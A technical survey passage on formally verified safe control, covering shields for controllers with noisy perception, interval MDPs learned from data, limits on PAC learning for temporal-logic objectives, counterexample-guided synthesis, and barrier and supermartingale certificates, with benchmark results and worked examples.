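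The first problem is that the update multiplies two unknowns, the probability y of being in a state after the action and the rate w of the report in that state. If y is at least L and w is at least l, then (y − L)(w − l) ≥ 0, so

yw ≥ Lw + ly − Ll.

The right-hand side is linear in y and w. This inequality and three similar ones for the other combinations of lower and upper bounds enclose all possible values of the product. The second problem is the division by N. Scaling all variables by a common factor so that the total becomes one removes the division without changing the result.

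The box contains every belief in the exact set, so the lowest total over the box cannot be higher than the true minimum. The approximation may block an action unnecessarily, but it never allows one that the exact set would rule out. It requires solving two linear programs per state at every step. For a system with 344 states, that is 688 programs, each with well over a thousand variables.

The method has a PAC guarantee. If the original shield keeps the system in a safe region with probability at least γ per step, the new one keeps it there for H steps with probability at least (βγ)ᴴ. This bound holds with the chosen confidence that the intervals contain the true rates. In the experiments γ is 1, so for β = 0.95 and 20 steps, the guaranteed probability is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. A guarantee of 0.95 over 20 steps would require a β of about 0.997.

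### Results on four benchmarks

Scarbro and Mangal compared five shields around a controller trained by deep Q-learning. One uses only the latest report. Another keeps a single belief, calculated from the measured rates without intervals. A third approximates the set of beliefs with 500 sampled beliefs, which takes less computation than the envelope but can miss the worst case. The other two are the envelope and the support-based shield that Carr, Jansen and colleagues published in 2023.

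The support is the set of states that are still possible after the reports so far. The support-based shield tracks this set and ignores how likely each state is. In advance, it solves a game whose vertices are supports instead of states. It permits an action only if the action is safe in every state of the current support.

The benchmarks were TaxiNet (16 states and 16 reports), a grid with obstacles (50 states but only three reports), the balancing task CartPole (82 states and 82 reports), and Refuel, a grid on which a vehicle must not run out of fuel (344 states and 29 reports). Each run succeeded, failed, or got stuck in a state where the shield blocked every action. The table gives the percentages of 200 runs that failed and that got stuck, at the threshold with the fewest failures.

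| Shield | TaxiNet | Obstacle | CartPole | Refuel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| latest report only | 8.5 / 91.5 | 1 / 99 | 1.5 / 0 | 0 / 97.5 |
| single belief | 35.5 / 15.5 | 16 / 52.5 | 1.5 / 0 | 0 / 84 |
| sampled beliefs | 26.5 / 26.5 | 8.5 / 86 | 0.5 / 0 | 0 / 100 |
| envelope | 25.5 / 21.5 | 5.5 / 80.5 | too slow | too slow |
| support-based | 9 / 91 | 1 / 99 | 1.5 / 0 | too many supports |

On CartPole, all the shields that could run did equally well. A single report there almost determines the state, so a more elaborate treatment of uncertainty helps little. On the obstacle grid, each report is compatible with many positions that require different moves, so the support-based shield and the shield that uses only the latest report both block nearly every move.

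The support-based shield did no better on TaxiNet, where its game has no winning support. The shield treats a state with probability 0.0001 the same as one with probability 0.49, and with a network as unreliable as TaxiNet, unlikely states are always possible. However, its result does not depend on the exact error rates, as long as the list of possible reports is correct.

The envelope had fewer failures than the single belief on both TaxiNet and the obstacle grid, even when Scarbro and Mangal chose the error rates within the intervals to cause as many failures as possible. A quarter of the TaxiNet runs still failed, although the shield's construction is sound. This is consistent with the guarantee, which is only 0.12 for the threshold of 0.9 used there. A shield that allows a 10 percent chance of an unsafe action at each step can let many runs fail over 20 steps, and no shield can recover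 information that the camera does not provide.

The envelope's advantage over the single belief is also less clear than it appears in the table. In a further TaxiNet test with unfavourable error rates, Scarbro and Mangal varied the width of the intervals at the same threshold. At its best setting, the envelope failed in 27 percent of runs and got stuck in 19.5 percent. The single belief failed in 29.5 percent and got stuck in 0.5 percent. The success rates were therefore 53.5 percent for the envelope and 70 percent for the single belief. Each decision took about 83 milliseconds with the envelope and 9 microseconds with the single belief. On this evidence, the single belief looks like the better choice for an engineer who does not need a proof.

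The two larger benchmarks, CartPole and Refuel, have no sound interval shield because the envelope's linear programs take too long, and the sampled version that replaces it has no guarantee. On Refuel, the sampled version blocked every run at its safest setting. If a few failures are acceptable, the shield that uses only the latest report did best on Refuel. At a low threshold, 97 percent of its runs succeeded and 3 percent failed. Refuel and the obstacle grid use invented error rates. The guarantee for TaxiNet and CartPole covers only their finite models, without a bound on the error from dividing continuous positions into classes.

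In a separate comparison on simulated TaxiNet images, a conformal shield blocked either too many actions or too few. With sets that contain the true state 99.5 percent of the time, it failed in 12.5 percent of runs and got stuck in 85.5 percent. At 95 percent, it never got stuck but failed in 75 percent of runs. The single belief succeeded in 38 percent of runs, more than the conformal shield did at any setting. Scarbro and Mangal attribute the difference to the fact that the conformal shield does not use earlier reports or the probabilities of the states within each set. All the images came from the same distribution, so the experiment does not test either approach under a distribution shift.

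## Synthesis on a learned model of the environment

The analysis of TaxiNet combined measured error rates for the camera with known rules for how the aircraft moves. Often these rules are unknown too, and engineers have to estimate them from data. For example, there are no exact equations for how wheels behave on a wet floor or how a cleaner pushes a cart. A solver that treats the estimates as exact may find a strategy that works in the model only because the estimates are wrong. Many methods therefore build an interval MDP, which gives a range for each transition probability, and look for a strategy that works for every choice of probabilities within those ranges.

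### From a learned model to probability intervals

The states of the interval MDP are again cells of the state space, plus one state for everything outside the region of interest. For each cell, command and possible next cell, we need an interval that contains the true transition probability from every point in the cell. The interval has to account for the random noise, the unknown position within the cell and the error of the learned model.

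Suppose a network predicts the robot's next position along a corridor. Bound propagation shows that, for every starting position in one cell, the prediction lies between 1.1 and 1.3 metres. The robot ends up at the predicted position plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. The probability that it lands in the cell from 1 to 2 metres is lowest when the prediction is farthest from the middle of that cell. This happens at 1.1 metres, one standard deviation from the edge, where the probability is 0.84. The probability is highest at 1.3 metres, where it is 0.999, so the interval for this transition probability is [0.84, 0.999].

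This interval is correct only if the network's predictions are accurate. If they can be off by 0.1 metres, the centre of the noise can lie anywhere from 1.0 to 1.4 metres, and the lower end of the interval drops to 0.5.

Gaussian process regression predicts a mean for each state and estimates this error with a standard deviation, which grows with the distance from the data. Under suitable assumptions, the true function stays within a fixed number of standard deviations of the mean everywhere, with high probability. One can then widen the range of predictions for each cell by the largest such error in the cell. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes a 2020 method that builds finite abstractions from Gaussian processes and gives Bayesian guarantees.

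The assumptions are hard to check. The user must choose a kernel, which is a function that expresses how closely the values at two states are related. A kernel that is too smooth makes the standard deviations too small. Nazeri, Mathiesen and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems*, describe obtaining valid error bounds as a significant challenge when the kernel's parameters are unknown.

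### The robust Bellman equation

An interval MDP is a game between the controller, which chooses an action a in each state s, and an adversary, which then chooses a probability distribution μ from the set P(s, a) of all distributions that fit the intervals. The adversary may choose differently each time the system returns to s. For the task of reaching a target while avoiding unsafe states, the guaranteed probability of success V satisfies

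V(s) = max over a of min over μ in P(s, a) of Σ μ(s′) · V(s′),

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. The value is 1 in the target and 0 in unsafe states. Robust value iteration starts with 0 everywhere else and applies the right-hand side repeatedly until the values stop changing.

Solving the inner minimisation takes only sorting. Suppose an action reaches the target with a probability in [0.6, 0.8], leads to an unsafe state with a probability in [0.1, 0.3], and leaves the system in its current cell with a probability in [0.1, 0.2]. The current estimates of the three values are 1, 0 and 0.5. The adversary first gives each outcome its lower bound, which uses up 0.8 of the probability. It then gives as much as possible of the remaining 0.2 to the outcome with the lowest value. The unsafe state can take all of it, so the worst distribution is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the new value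 is

0.6 · 1 + 0.3 · 0 + 0.1 · 0.5 = 0.65.

In the best case, the remaining 0.2 goes to the target, and the value is 0.8 + 0.1 · 0.5 = 0.85. The controller compares actions by their worst cases, so it would choose a second action known to succeed with probability 0.7, even though the first might succeed more often.

If the first action is the only one available, the next iteration uses 0.65 as the value of staying and gives 0.665. The values converge to 2/3. Because the iteration starts from zero, every intermediate value is also a valid lower bound, apart from rounding errors, so stopping early preserves the guarantee.

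For richer specifications, the solver runs the same iteration on pairs of a cell and a state of an automaton for the formula.

### Neural networks as models of the dynamics

Adams, Lahijanian and Laurenti (2022), in *Formal Control Synthesis for Stochastic Neural Network Dynamic Models*, synthesised controllers for systems whose dynamics are trained neural networks, one for each command, plus Gaussian noise. They bounded each network on each cell with linear functions and computed the probability intervals as in the corridor example. Their specifications were LTL formulas over finite runs.

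The method starts with a coarse grid and refines it where uncertainty matters most. Each cell's score is the gap between the upper and lower bounds on success from that cell, multiplied by the total width of the intervals on the transitions into it. The method splits the highest-scoring cells, each along the axis that the network's linear bounds stretch most.

In one case study, a car with a three-dimensional state had to overtake an obstacle, and its commands selected one of seven feedback controllers. The final abstraction had about 10,000 states, a fifth as many as a uniform grid at the finest resolution would have needed, and the whole process took 36 minutes. A two-dimensional system that had to visit two regions and avoid obstacles required 65 seconds and 1,500 states. The largest case, which had five dimensions and networks with five hidden layers of 100 neurons each, required about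 two hours and 15,000 states.

Adams and colleagues sorted the car's starting states by whether the probability of success was guaranteed to be at least 0.95, guaranteed to be lower, or undecided. Refinement settled most of the undecided states. In the five-dimensional case, large parts of the domain had bounds close to one or zero. This is a good result for so few states, because a uniform grid with 15,000 cells in five dimensions would have only about seven intervals per axis.

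The theorem behind these bounds applies only to the networks. The intervals account for the noise, the size of the cells and the linear approximation of each network, but not for the difference between the network and the system it was trained to imitate.

In the master's thesis *Formal Control of an Inverted Pendulum on a Cart via Stochastic Abstractions*, ten Voorde (2024) criticises earlier work for validating only the network model. Ten Voorde applied the same method to a cart that balances a pendulum, compared runs of the network with runs of the system under the synthesised policy, and concluded that the guarantees are relevant to the actual system. The comparison is useful evidence about one pendulum, but it does not bound the error in states that the test runs did not visit.

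### Intervals directly from samples

Other methods estimate the intervals directly from observed transitions, without fitting a model. *DARSY* (Badings, Gracia and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that needs only a simulator and a Lipschitz constant. A Lipschitz constant L limits how quickly the dynamics can vary with the state, so under the same command and noise, two states a distance d apart move to states at most L · d apart.

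For each cell and command, DARSY simulates many transitions from states in the cell. Around each observed next state, it draws a ball whose radius is L times the distance from the sampled starting state to the farthest point of the cell. Under the same noise, every state in the cell would have moved into this ball. DARSY then counts how many balls lie entirely inside a given next cell and how many touch it. The first count gives the lower end of a Clopper–Pearson interval, and the second gives the upper end.

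With 1,000 samples, 700 balls inside the next cell and 850 touching it, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.67 to 0.87. The 150 balls that cross the cell's edge account for 0.15 of the interval's width of 0.2. More samples would not reduce this part, which shrinks only with smaller cells, and each new cell needs its own samples.

Like Scarbro and Mangal, Badings and colleagues divide the permitted probability of error among all the intervals. This leaves loose upper bounds for cells that no sample reached. The tool's pendulum benchmark has a grid of 200 by 200 cells and three commands, so there are 4.8 billion possible transitions. With 10,000 samples for each cell and command, the upper bound for an unreached cell would still be about 0.0026. The adversary could then assign all the probability that the lower bounds leave free to the worst few hundred of these cells.

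DARSY therefore uses two batches of samples. The first selects a box of likely next cells, and the second, independent batch supplies the intervals for those cells. A single interval covers all outcomes outside the box, which the tool counts as failures. The tool can also group neighbouring cells into blocks and bound the probability of each block. A ball that crosses the border between two cells is inside neither, but it may be inside their block, so the block's interval is often much tighter.

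Badings, Romao and colleagues already published a method in 2023 that samples the noise separately from the dynamics, for systems with known linear dynamics and an unknown noise distribution. Nazeri, Badings and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Yet Formal Policy Synthesis for Stochastic Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, extended it to nonlinear dynamics that can only be sampled. In their abstraction, an action means "steer to this target region before noise is added", and it is available in a cell only if every state in the cell has a command that achieves this. The command can depend on the exact state, so the method relies on an alternating simulation instead of a feedback refinement.

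Nazeri and colleagues tested the method on a pendulum, an oscillator and a parking car. With 10,000 noise samples and 95 percent confidence in the whole abstraction, they obtained useful lower bounds on the probability of success. For the car, the bounds were higher than those obtained with the earlier way of computing intervals from the same number of samples. They state that the method needs a lot of data and works only for systems with few state variables.

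The factored method of Nazeri, Mathiesen and colleagues needs less memory because it estimates the next state one coordinate at a time. With κ intervals per axis and n axes, an ordinary interval MDP stores 2κ²ⁿ bounds for each command, while the factored one stores 2nκⁿ⁺¹. For 20 intervals on each of four axes, the ordinary MDP stores 51 billion bounds and the factored one 26 million. A ball also no longer has to fit inside a cell along all axes at once, which makes the probability intervals tighter. On five systems with up to four dimensions, the method raised the guaranteed probability of success by up to 25 percentage points over an ordinary interval MDP. It reduced memory use by a factor of up to 23, far below the theoretical factor, probably because ordinary abstractions leave out most of the possible transitions.

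The saving depends on noise affecting each coordinate independently. A gust of wind that pushes a drone sideways and downwards at once violates this assumption. Switching to coordinates in which the disturbances are independent sometimes solves the problem.

### The model, the simulator and the real system

The following table lists what each guarantee covers. The methods based on samples give PAC guarantees.

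| Method | What the bound is about | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Adams and colleagues | the trained networks plus noise | nothing about the real system |
| Gaussian processes | the system that produced the data | a suitable kernel and noise model |
| Nazeri and colleagues, 2025 | the system that produced the data | a Lipschitz constant and independent noise added at each step |
| Badings and colleagues | the system that produced the data | a Lipschitz constant and independent noise at each step |
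| Nazeri and colleagues, 2026 | the system that produced the data | as for DARSY, plus independent noise in each coordinate |

Gracia and Lahijanian (2025), in *Data-Driven Control via Conditional Mean Embeddings*, also include the learning error in their uncertain MDP. They learn the distribution of the next state with a kernel method and test the result on a temperature-control problem.

In practice, the data usually come from a simulator, because DARSY must repeatedly start the system from chosen states. The lower bound then holds for the simulator, and extending it to the physical machine requires a second argument. Badings and colleagues note that the same technique would work with data from physical experiments, but an experimenter would have to collect thousands of transitions from every cell, which is hard to do with a real car.

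The Lipschitz constant is also an assumption that data alone cannot confirm. Suppose a strip of wet floor five centimetres wide makes the robot slide. If none of the samples starts in the strip, a constant estimated from them will be too small, the balls will be too small, and the computed bound may be false. Badings and colleagues suggest getting the constant from expert knowledge or from a worst-case analysis of equations with unknown parameters. Statistical estimates are also possible, but require further assumptions about smoothness.

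Finally, the assumption of independent noise rules out an environment that reacts to the robot. A cleaner who sees the robot and hurries to get the cart through first is responding to the robot's movement, and no number of samples collected in an empty hall would show this behaviour.

### Separate data for finding a safe set and certifying it

*Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) uses data to build a shield for reinforcement learning. A probabilistic controlled invariant set is a set of safe states such that, from each state, some policy keeps the system in the set for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε. These sets are a probabilistic counterpart of Neider and Markgraf's winning sets.

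In a linear MDP, the probability that a state x and a command u lead into a set A has the form

P(A | x, u) = Σ φᵢ(x, u) · νᵢ(A),

where the features φᵢ are known functions and the νᵢ are unknown. The system's motion need not be linear. The useful consequence is that the expected value of any function of the next state is a weighted sum of the same features, so ordinary regression can estimate it. Hashimoto and colleagues subtract a margin for statistical error from each estimate. Working backwards over N steps, they get a cautious estimate of the probability of staying in a given set. They remove all states where it is below 1 − ε, and repeat the calculation with the smaller set until no more states drop out.

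The remaining set is only a candidate, because the data used as evidence of its safety also guided the search. The search tends to keep both states that are safe and states that only look safe in those data. For example, if 200 routes through a hospital each have a true collision rate of one percent per crossing, a given route has a 0.05 probability of passing 299 test crossings without a collision, so about ten routes will pass. An engineer who tests all 200 and picks one that passed has learned almost nothing about that route. Another 299 crossings on the chosen route would be a valid test, because their results did not influence the choice.

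Hashimoto and colleagues therefore divide the data into two independent parts. They use the first to find a candidate set Ω and the second to calculate once, cautiously, the states from which the system can stay in Ω. They accept Ω if this calculation retains every state of Ω. Because the second part played no role in choosing Ω, the error margins apply to Ω as they would to any set fixed in advance. A set that passes is a true invariant set with the chosen confidence.

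The certification data should come from a separate copy of the environment with its own random seed and a fixed policy, and the learner must never train on them. Each time the shield is updated, the new candidate needs fresh certification data. The regression for each of the N backward steps also needs its own data, since it estimates the average of a function already fitted at the later steps.

DARSY and the factored method do not need this split between synthesis and certification, because their intervals contain the true probabilities for all transitions at once. A bound computed from correct intervals is valid for every strategy, including the one that looks best on the same data. However, each interval must have a smaller permitted error probability. If that probability is divided by a million, the upper bound for an unobserved transition becomes about five to six times larger, and keeping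 the same bound requires about five to six times as many samples.

*Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (2025) uses an interval MDP only as a heuristic for designing a policy, so the intervals need not contain the true probabilities. It then certifies the finished policy from the data using a separate statistical theorem, which avoids much of the conservatism that comes with requiring correct intervals.

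Hashimoto and colleagues tested their shield on a version of MountainCar, in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. They used a grid of 200 positions by 30 velocities, and 108 features. With deep Q-learning, the shield raised the number of training runs that stayed within the safe region throughout from 9 of 30 to all 30, and the number that reached the goal from 23 to 28. With SARSA, another learning algorithm, the shield also made all 30 runs safe, but the number that reached the goal fell from 23 to 20, presumably because the car needs speed near the boundary.

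These results do not test the theorem, because the experiment used a tuning parameter in place of the proved error margin and the car's dynamics contain no randomness. The method also requires an initial safe set. Even a certified set gives a limited guarantee over a long run. With N = 1 and ε = 0.001, the bound for 4,000 steps is 0.999⁴⁰⁰⁰, or less than two percent.

### What interaction alone cannot establish

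For most temporal-logic objectives, no algorithm can learn from interaction with the environment without any of these assumptions and still give a PAC guarantee. Such a guarantee means that, after a number of steps fixed in advance, the learned policy is nearly optimal with high probability. The number of steps may depend on the size of the MDP, the permitted error and the confidence, but not on the unknown transition probabilities.

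A robot must repeatedly choose between a left and a right corridor and must never collide. One corridor is safe, and each trip through the other ends in a collision with probability p > 0, but the robot does not know which is which. Always choosing the safe corridor satisfies the requirement with probability one, while a robot that always chooses the other eventually collides with probability one, however small p is.

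Suppose an algorithm is guaranteed to return a good policy after a million trips. If p is 10⁻⁸, the chance that a collision occurs during those trips is at most one percent. Otherwise, the data are the same whether the left or the right corridor is dangerous, so the algorithm must return the same policy for both cases. A policy that keeps using both corridors fails in either case, and a policy that settles on one fails if that one is dangerous. Tossing a coin once and sticking to the result succeeds with probability one half, which is the best any policy can achieve in both cases, while the optimum is one. If the guarantee applies after a billion trips, the same argument works with a smaller p.

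Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2022) proved in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* that no PAC algorithm exists for safety specifications. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2022) showed in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that a PAC algorithm exists for exactly those LTL formulas whose truth is settled after a fixed number of steps. These include "no collision in the next thousand steps" but not "never collide" or "eventually arrive".

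The methods based on sampled intervals are consistent with these theorems because they guarantee a true lower bound, not a nearly optimal policy. In the example, they could never set the collision probability in either corridor to zero. If the upper bound on that probability is 0.002 per trip, the guaranteed probability of safety is 0.97 for 15 trips and 0.14 for a thousand. For an unlimited number of trips it is zero, which is correct but useless. DARSY therefore handles safety only over a finite horizon.

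Additional knowledge can make learning possible again. If every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.01, 459 trips without a collision show with 99 percent confidence that a corridor is safe. A map of the possible transitions would also solve the example, since it would show which corridor can lead to a collision. Such a map is not enough for other objectives. Suppose two actions nearly always leave the robot where it is. When the robot does move, one action leads to the goal twice as often as to a collision, and the other does the reverse. The map is the same for both actions, so the robot can tell them apart only by waiting for the rare moves. A lower bound on the transition probabilities or an upper limit on the wait removes this difficulty.

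Whether data can show which transitions are possible depends on the assumptions. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes conditions under which enough sampled trajectories show whether each transition probability is exactly zero or clearly positive. If only a Lipschitz constant is known, some probability intervals may still have a lower bound of zero, because the enlarged sets of next states can include transitions that never appear in the data.

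Discounting restores learnability by changing the objective. With a discount factor of 0.99 and p = 10⁻⁸, the dangerous corridor lowers the robot's score by only about one millionth, so a learner that picks it is still nearly optimal. The algorithm then has a PAC guarantee, but for a score that is almost perfect even when the robot is certain to collide eventually. Whether this is acceptable depends on the length of the mission. The probability of a collision is at most 0.00001 over a thousand trips, but a collision is almost certain over a billion.

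## Learning a controller or a proof and then checking it

No amount of interaction with an unknown environment can show that a robot will never collide, but an engineer who has a model of the environment may be able to check this exactly. Training then only has to produce a candidate solution, such as a controller or a proof that a controller is safe. A checker either accepts the candidate or returns a counterexample, which goes into the training data for the next attempt. The guarantee depends only on the checker and the model, so poor training can waste time but cannot produce a false guarantee.

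This approach is useful because checking a solution is often much easier than finding one. For LTL specifications, synthesis takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, while checking a finished controller takes singly exponential time. The checker should also be tested, since several neural network verifiers returned wrong results in the 2025 competition.

### Learning a winning set from counterexamples

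Neider and Markgraf use this loop for safety games with infinitely many vertices, where the usual fixpoint computation may never end. A learner proposes a set of vertices, and a program called the teacher checks the four conditions for a winning set. If one of them fails, the teacher returns the matching type of example:

- A positive example is an initial vertex that the set lacks.
- A negative example is an unsafe vertex in the set.
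- An existential example is a controller vertex in the set whose edges all leave it, together with the vertices they lead to. Any later set that contains this vertex must contain at least one of its successors.
- A universal example is an environment vertex in the set with at least one edge that leaves it. Any later set that contains this vertex must contain all its successors.

Positive and negative examples alone would not be enough. The teacher does not have a winning set either, so for most safe vertices it cannot determine whether they belong in one. It can only show that the proposed set is inconsistent.

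In the running example, a robot moves along an endless line, one unit to the left or right at each step. The controller chooses the direction when the robot is in [0, 1), [2, 3) or any other unit interval that begins with an even number, and the environment chooses it everywhere else. The robot starts in [0, 1) and must never go below 0.

| Proposed set | What is wrong | The teacher's reply |
|---|---|---|
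| empty set | lacks the initial vertices | the set must contain 0 |
| whole line | contains unsafe vertices | the set must not contain −1 |
| [0, 1) | the controller has to leave it | a set with 0 must contain −1 or 1 |
| [0, 2) | the environment can leave it | a set with 1 must contain both 0 and 2 |
| [0, 3) | nothing | accepted |

Finding the accepted set took five proposals, although the game has uncountably many vertices. The set also gives the strategy, which is to move right from [0, 1) and left from [2, 3).

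The teacher works with formulas instead of lists of vertices. In the prototype, DT-Synth, the solver Z3 looks for a vertex that violates one of the conditions. The method requires each vertex to have finitely many successors, because otherwise an existential or universal example could be infinitely long.

The learner represents each set as a decision tree. An existing algorithm can learn trees from rules of the form "if these points are all in the set, then so is that one". An existential example instead requires that if a vertex is in the set, then so is at least one of its successors. Equivalently, if all the successors are in the set's complement, then so is the vertex, which is a rule of the form the algorithm accepts. Neider and Markgraf therefore learn a tree for the complement and swap the labels on its leaves.

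Whether the loop must end depends on which tests the tree may use. Each proposal agrees with all earlier examples, so the learner never proposes the same wrong set twice. A finite list of tests can describe only finitely many sets, so the loop must end. It ends with a winning set if some tree over these tests describes one, and otherwise the learner reports that no tree fits the examples. That report does not mean the game is lost, because a winning set of another form may exist. If the tree may compare a coordinate with any number, the loop still finds a winning set whenever a tree can express one, but it may run forever when none can. No algorithm avoids this problem entirely, because these games can simulate arbitrary computer programs, so who wins is undecidable.

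Neider and Markgraf tested DT-Synth on twelve games, mostly about robots on endless grids. It solved ten of them in 101 seconds in total. They compared it with two tools from *An Automaton Learning Approach to Solving Safety Games over Infinite Graphs* (Neider and Topcu, 2016), which use the same four types of example but represent sets by finite automata. One solved the same ten games in 185 seconds but is not guaranteed to find a solution, and the other solved seven. DT-Synth also needed fewer proposals. In a game where one robot has to stay close to another, it made 11, while the automaton learners made 300 and 352.

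The two games that DT-Synth failed to solve within 15 minutes were versions of the Cinderella game. In each round, a stepmother distributes one unit of water among five buckets in a circle, and Cinderella then empties two neighbouring ones. She loses if a bucket overflows. Decision trees can describe a winning set for this game, so the loop would have ended eventually, but the theorem gives no useful time limit. The tool CONSYNTH solved the version with larger buckets in 765 seconds, using a template that restricted Cinderella's strategy to a machine with five states. With six states it needed 1,210 seconds, and with seven it found no solution in 48 hours. A good guess about the form of the solution can therefore matter more than the search method.

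### Storing transitions and controllers in networks

If the game is finite but too large for working memory, the check can go through every case. Majumdar and colleagues do this to find how far they have to widen the predictions of the networks that store the transitions. These networks are used only on cases they were trained on, so overfitting does no harm.

The algorithm trains two such networks to find the winning cells, those from which a robot can reach its goal. It works backwards from the goal. In each round, the first network predicts candidate cells that could lead into the cells added last, and the second predicts where each candidate leads under each command. The algorithm adds a candidate only if some command keeps the whole widened prediction inside the set of cells already known to be winning. The guarantee depends only on the second network's predictions, because missing a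 candidate would make the winning set smaller but not wrong.

Majumdar and colleagues tested two ways to correct the networks. The first widens every prediction by the largest error on any pair of cell and command. It reduced memory use by a factor of 131,000 on average and about 750,000 in the best case, but it added an average of 59 extra transitions for every 100 original ones. The second stores an exact list of transitions for the pairs on which the network is wrong. It added only three per 100, but reduced memory use by a factor of about 2,000 on average. Extra transitions can shrink the winning region, so the choice is between saving memory and keeping that region large.

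The largest model was a car with a five-dimensional state. Storing its transitions would have taken 364 gigabytes of memory, and only 100 were available. The two networks took up less than half a megabyte. Preparing them took about 50 hours, and synthesis took another five.

Because the finished controller has to fit on a small chip, Majumdar and colleagues store it in a further network with a table of exceptions. They report that this reduces its size by a factor of 7,130 on average and 31,800 for the five-dimensional car, where the controller shrank from 47 gigabytes to 1.5 megabytes. These figures seem to leave out the exceptions, because two models with different numbers of exceptions have the same reported size. For the five-dimensional car, the network is wrong in 0.45 percent of the winning cells. If these cells take up the same share of the original table, storing them adds about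 210 megabytes, and the reduction falls to a factor of roughly 220. This is still useful, but 210 megabytes is a lot for a small chip.

The guarantee also depends on the finite abstraction, which in these experiments came from sampled trajectories and was correct only with a certain confidence. If the abstraction lacks a transition, checking every case in it will not reveal the omission.

A network can also be used to choose which part of an abstraction to build. Sun and Shoukry (2021), in *NNSynth*, train a network to control the system and record its command at the centre of each cell. They then compute transitions only for this command and its neighbours, and synthesise a controller from this local abstraction. With two inputs of 40 levels each, for example, a full abstraction has 1,600 commands per cell, while a neighbourhood of two levels in each direction has 25. If the best controller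 is not good enough, they train a network to imitate it, improve this network further and repeat. They report that this was more than 50 times as fast as existing tools on high-dimensional systems, and in some cases more than 100 times. They measure success by its probability averaged over all starting cells, so the probability from some cells can be lower. A failure shows only that no good controller exists near the network's commands.

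### Neural solvers for temporal logic

In LTL synthesis, a network can propose a whole controller from the formula. An early attempt, *Towards Neural-Guided Program Synthesis for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019), instead uses learning to guide a search. It translates the formula into an automaton that may visit certain rejecting states only finitely often. Requiring the controller to keep the number of these visits below a fixed limit turns the problem into a safety game. A network learns to predict how high the count will rise after each action, and the search follows these predictions. A verifier checks the resulting program. The method worked for relatively small specifications.

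In *NeuroSynt*, Cosler, Hahn and colleagues trained a Transformer to translate a formula directly into a circuit. The network is the same type as those behind today's language models but much smaller, with 14.8 million parameters. They trained it on 600,000 formulas with solutions from Strix, a leading symbolic solver. If no controller exists, the network has to output a strategy for the environment that proves this. A model checker checks every answer, which takes 0.35 seconds on average. A symbolic solver runs in parallel and supplies an answer if the network fails.

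On the 1,075 benchmarks of the 2022 synthesis competition, the network alone solved 374, or 34.8 percent. The symbolic solver BoSy solved 347 with a two-minute time limit. Strix solved far more than either, but Strix combined with the network solved 31 benchmarks that Strix alone could not solve in an hour. All the symbolic tools together solved 945, and the network solved another 20. The network took 8.6 seconds on average, and its running time barely depended on the formula. On benchmarks that both the network and Strix solved, the network's circuits had 55 percent fewer memory cells.

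Nearly all of the 20 new solutions concern larger and larger versions of an arbiter that must grant two requests at once, which is impossible. The network contributed mostly by finding the environment's strategy in such cases. Cosler and colleagues also built the training formulas from assumptions and guarantees extracted from the same competition benchmarks. The network had seen many parts of the benchmarks, though not the complete benchmarks, so its score is weak evidence of how it would perform on specifications from elsewhere.

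The network seems to have learned to do more than copy Strix. On formulas generated in the same way as the training data, 84 percent of its circuits were correct, but only 39 percent were identical to Strix's. It also solved a third of the generated formulas on which Strix had timed out after two minutes. Cosler and colleagues suggest that larger networks would do better. Their software lets others add new solvers, and a language model could replace the network without weakening the guarantee, because the model checker checks every circuit in the same way.

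### Barrier functions

Systems with real-valued states rarely have a winning set that is easy to list or to describe by a small tree. A barrier function B describes one by assigning a number to every state. It must satisfy three conditions:

- B(x) ≤ 0 at every initial state.
- B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state.
- From every state with B(x) ≤ 0, the controller's action leads only to states where B is again at most zero, whatever the disturbance.

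The states with B(x) ≤ 0 then include all the initial states and no unsafe ones, and the system cannot leave this set. This is a winning set for a fixed controller, and it proves that runs of any length are safe.

For the water tank whose network drains everything above two metres, B(x) = 1.25 − x is a barrier function. It is positive exactly at the unsafe levels, those below 1.25 metres. A level above two metres drops to two, and any other level stays the same, so no safe level leads to an unsafe one. Showing this with the abstraction required several cells and their transitions.

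Checking a barrier function still requires good bounds on the network. If levels below two metres are unsafe, 2 − x is a valid barrier function, but plain interval arithmetic cannot confirm it, for the same reason that splitting the tank's cells never removed the false alarm.

### The reach-avoid supermartingale

When the disturbances are random and have no upper limit, no set of states may be impossible to leave. The certificate then has to bound a probability. The reach-avoid supermartingale that Žikelić and colleagues introduced does this for systems that must reach a target while avoiding unsafe states. It is also the type of certificate on which CLAPS relies. For a required probability p, it is a function V that is never negative and satisfies three conditions:

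- V(x) ≤ 1 at every initial state.
- V(x) ≥ 1/(1 − p) at every unsafe state.
- At every state outside the target where V(x) is below 1/(1 − p), the expected value of V after one step is at most V(x) − ε, for some fixed ε > 0.

A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value never exceeds its current value. For p = 0.95, the threshold 1/(1 − p) is 20.

The proof follows the value of V along a run and stops when the system reaches the target or the value reaches 20 or more. The value starts at 1 or less and never increases in expectation, so its average when the run stops is at most 1. Since V is never negative, this average would exceed 0.05 × 20 = 1 if more than 5 percent of runs stopped at 20 or above, so at most 5 percent do. Every run stops with probability 1, because each step lowers the expected value by at least ε and the value cannot fall below zero, so a run takes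 at most 1/ε steps on average. The remaining runs, at least 95 percent, therefore reach the target. They do so without entering an unsafe state, because every unsafe state has a value of at least 20.

Suppose a robot is two metres from its charger, with a staircase three metres behind it. At each step, it moves one metre towards the charger with probability 0.8 and slips back one metre with probability 0.2. One valid certificate is a function whose value triples with each metre away from the charger.

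| Distance from the charger | V | Expected V after one step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m (charger) | 0.11 | – |
| 1 m | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| 2 m (start) | 1 | 0.87 |
| 3 m | 3 | 2.6 |
| 4 m | 9 | 7.8 |
| 5 m (staircase) | 27 | – |

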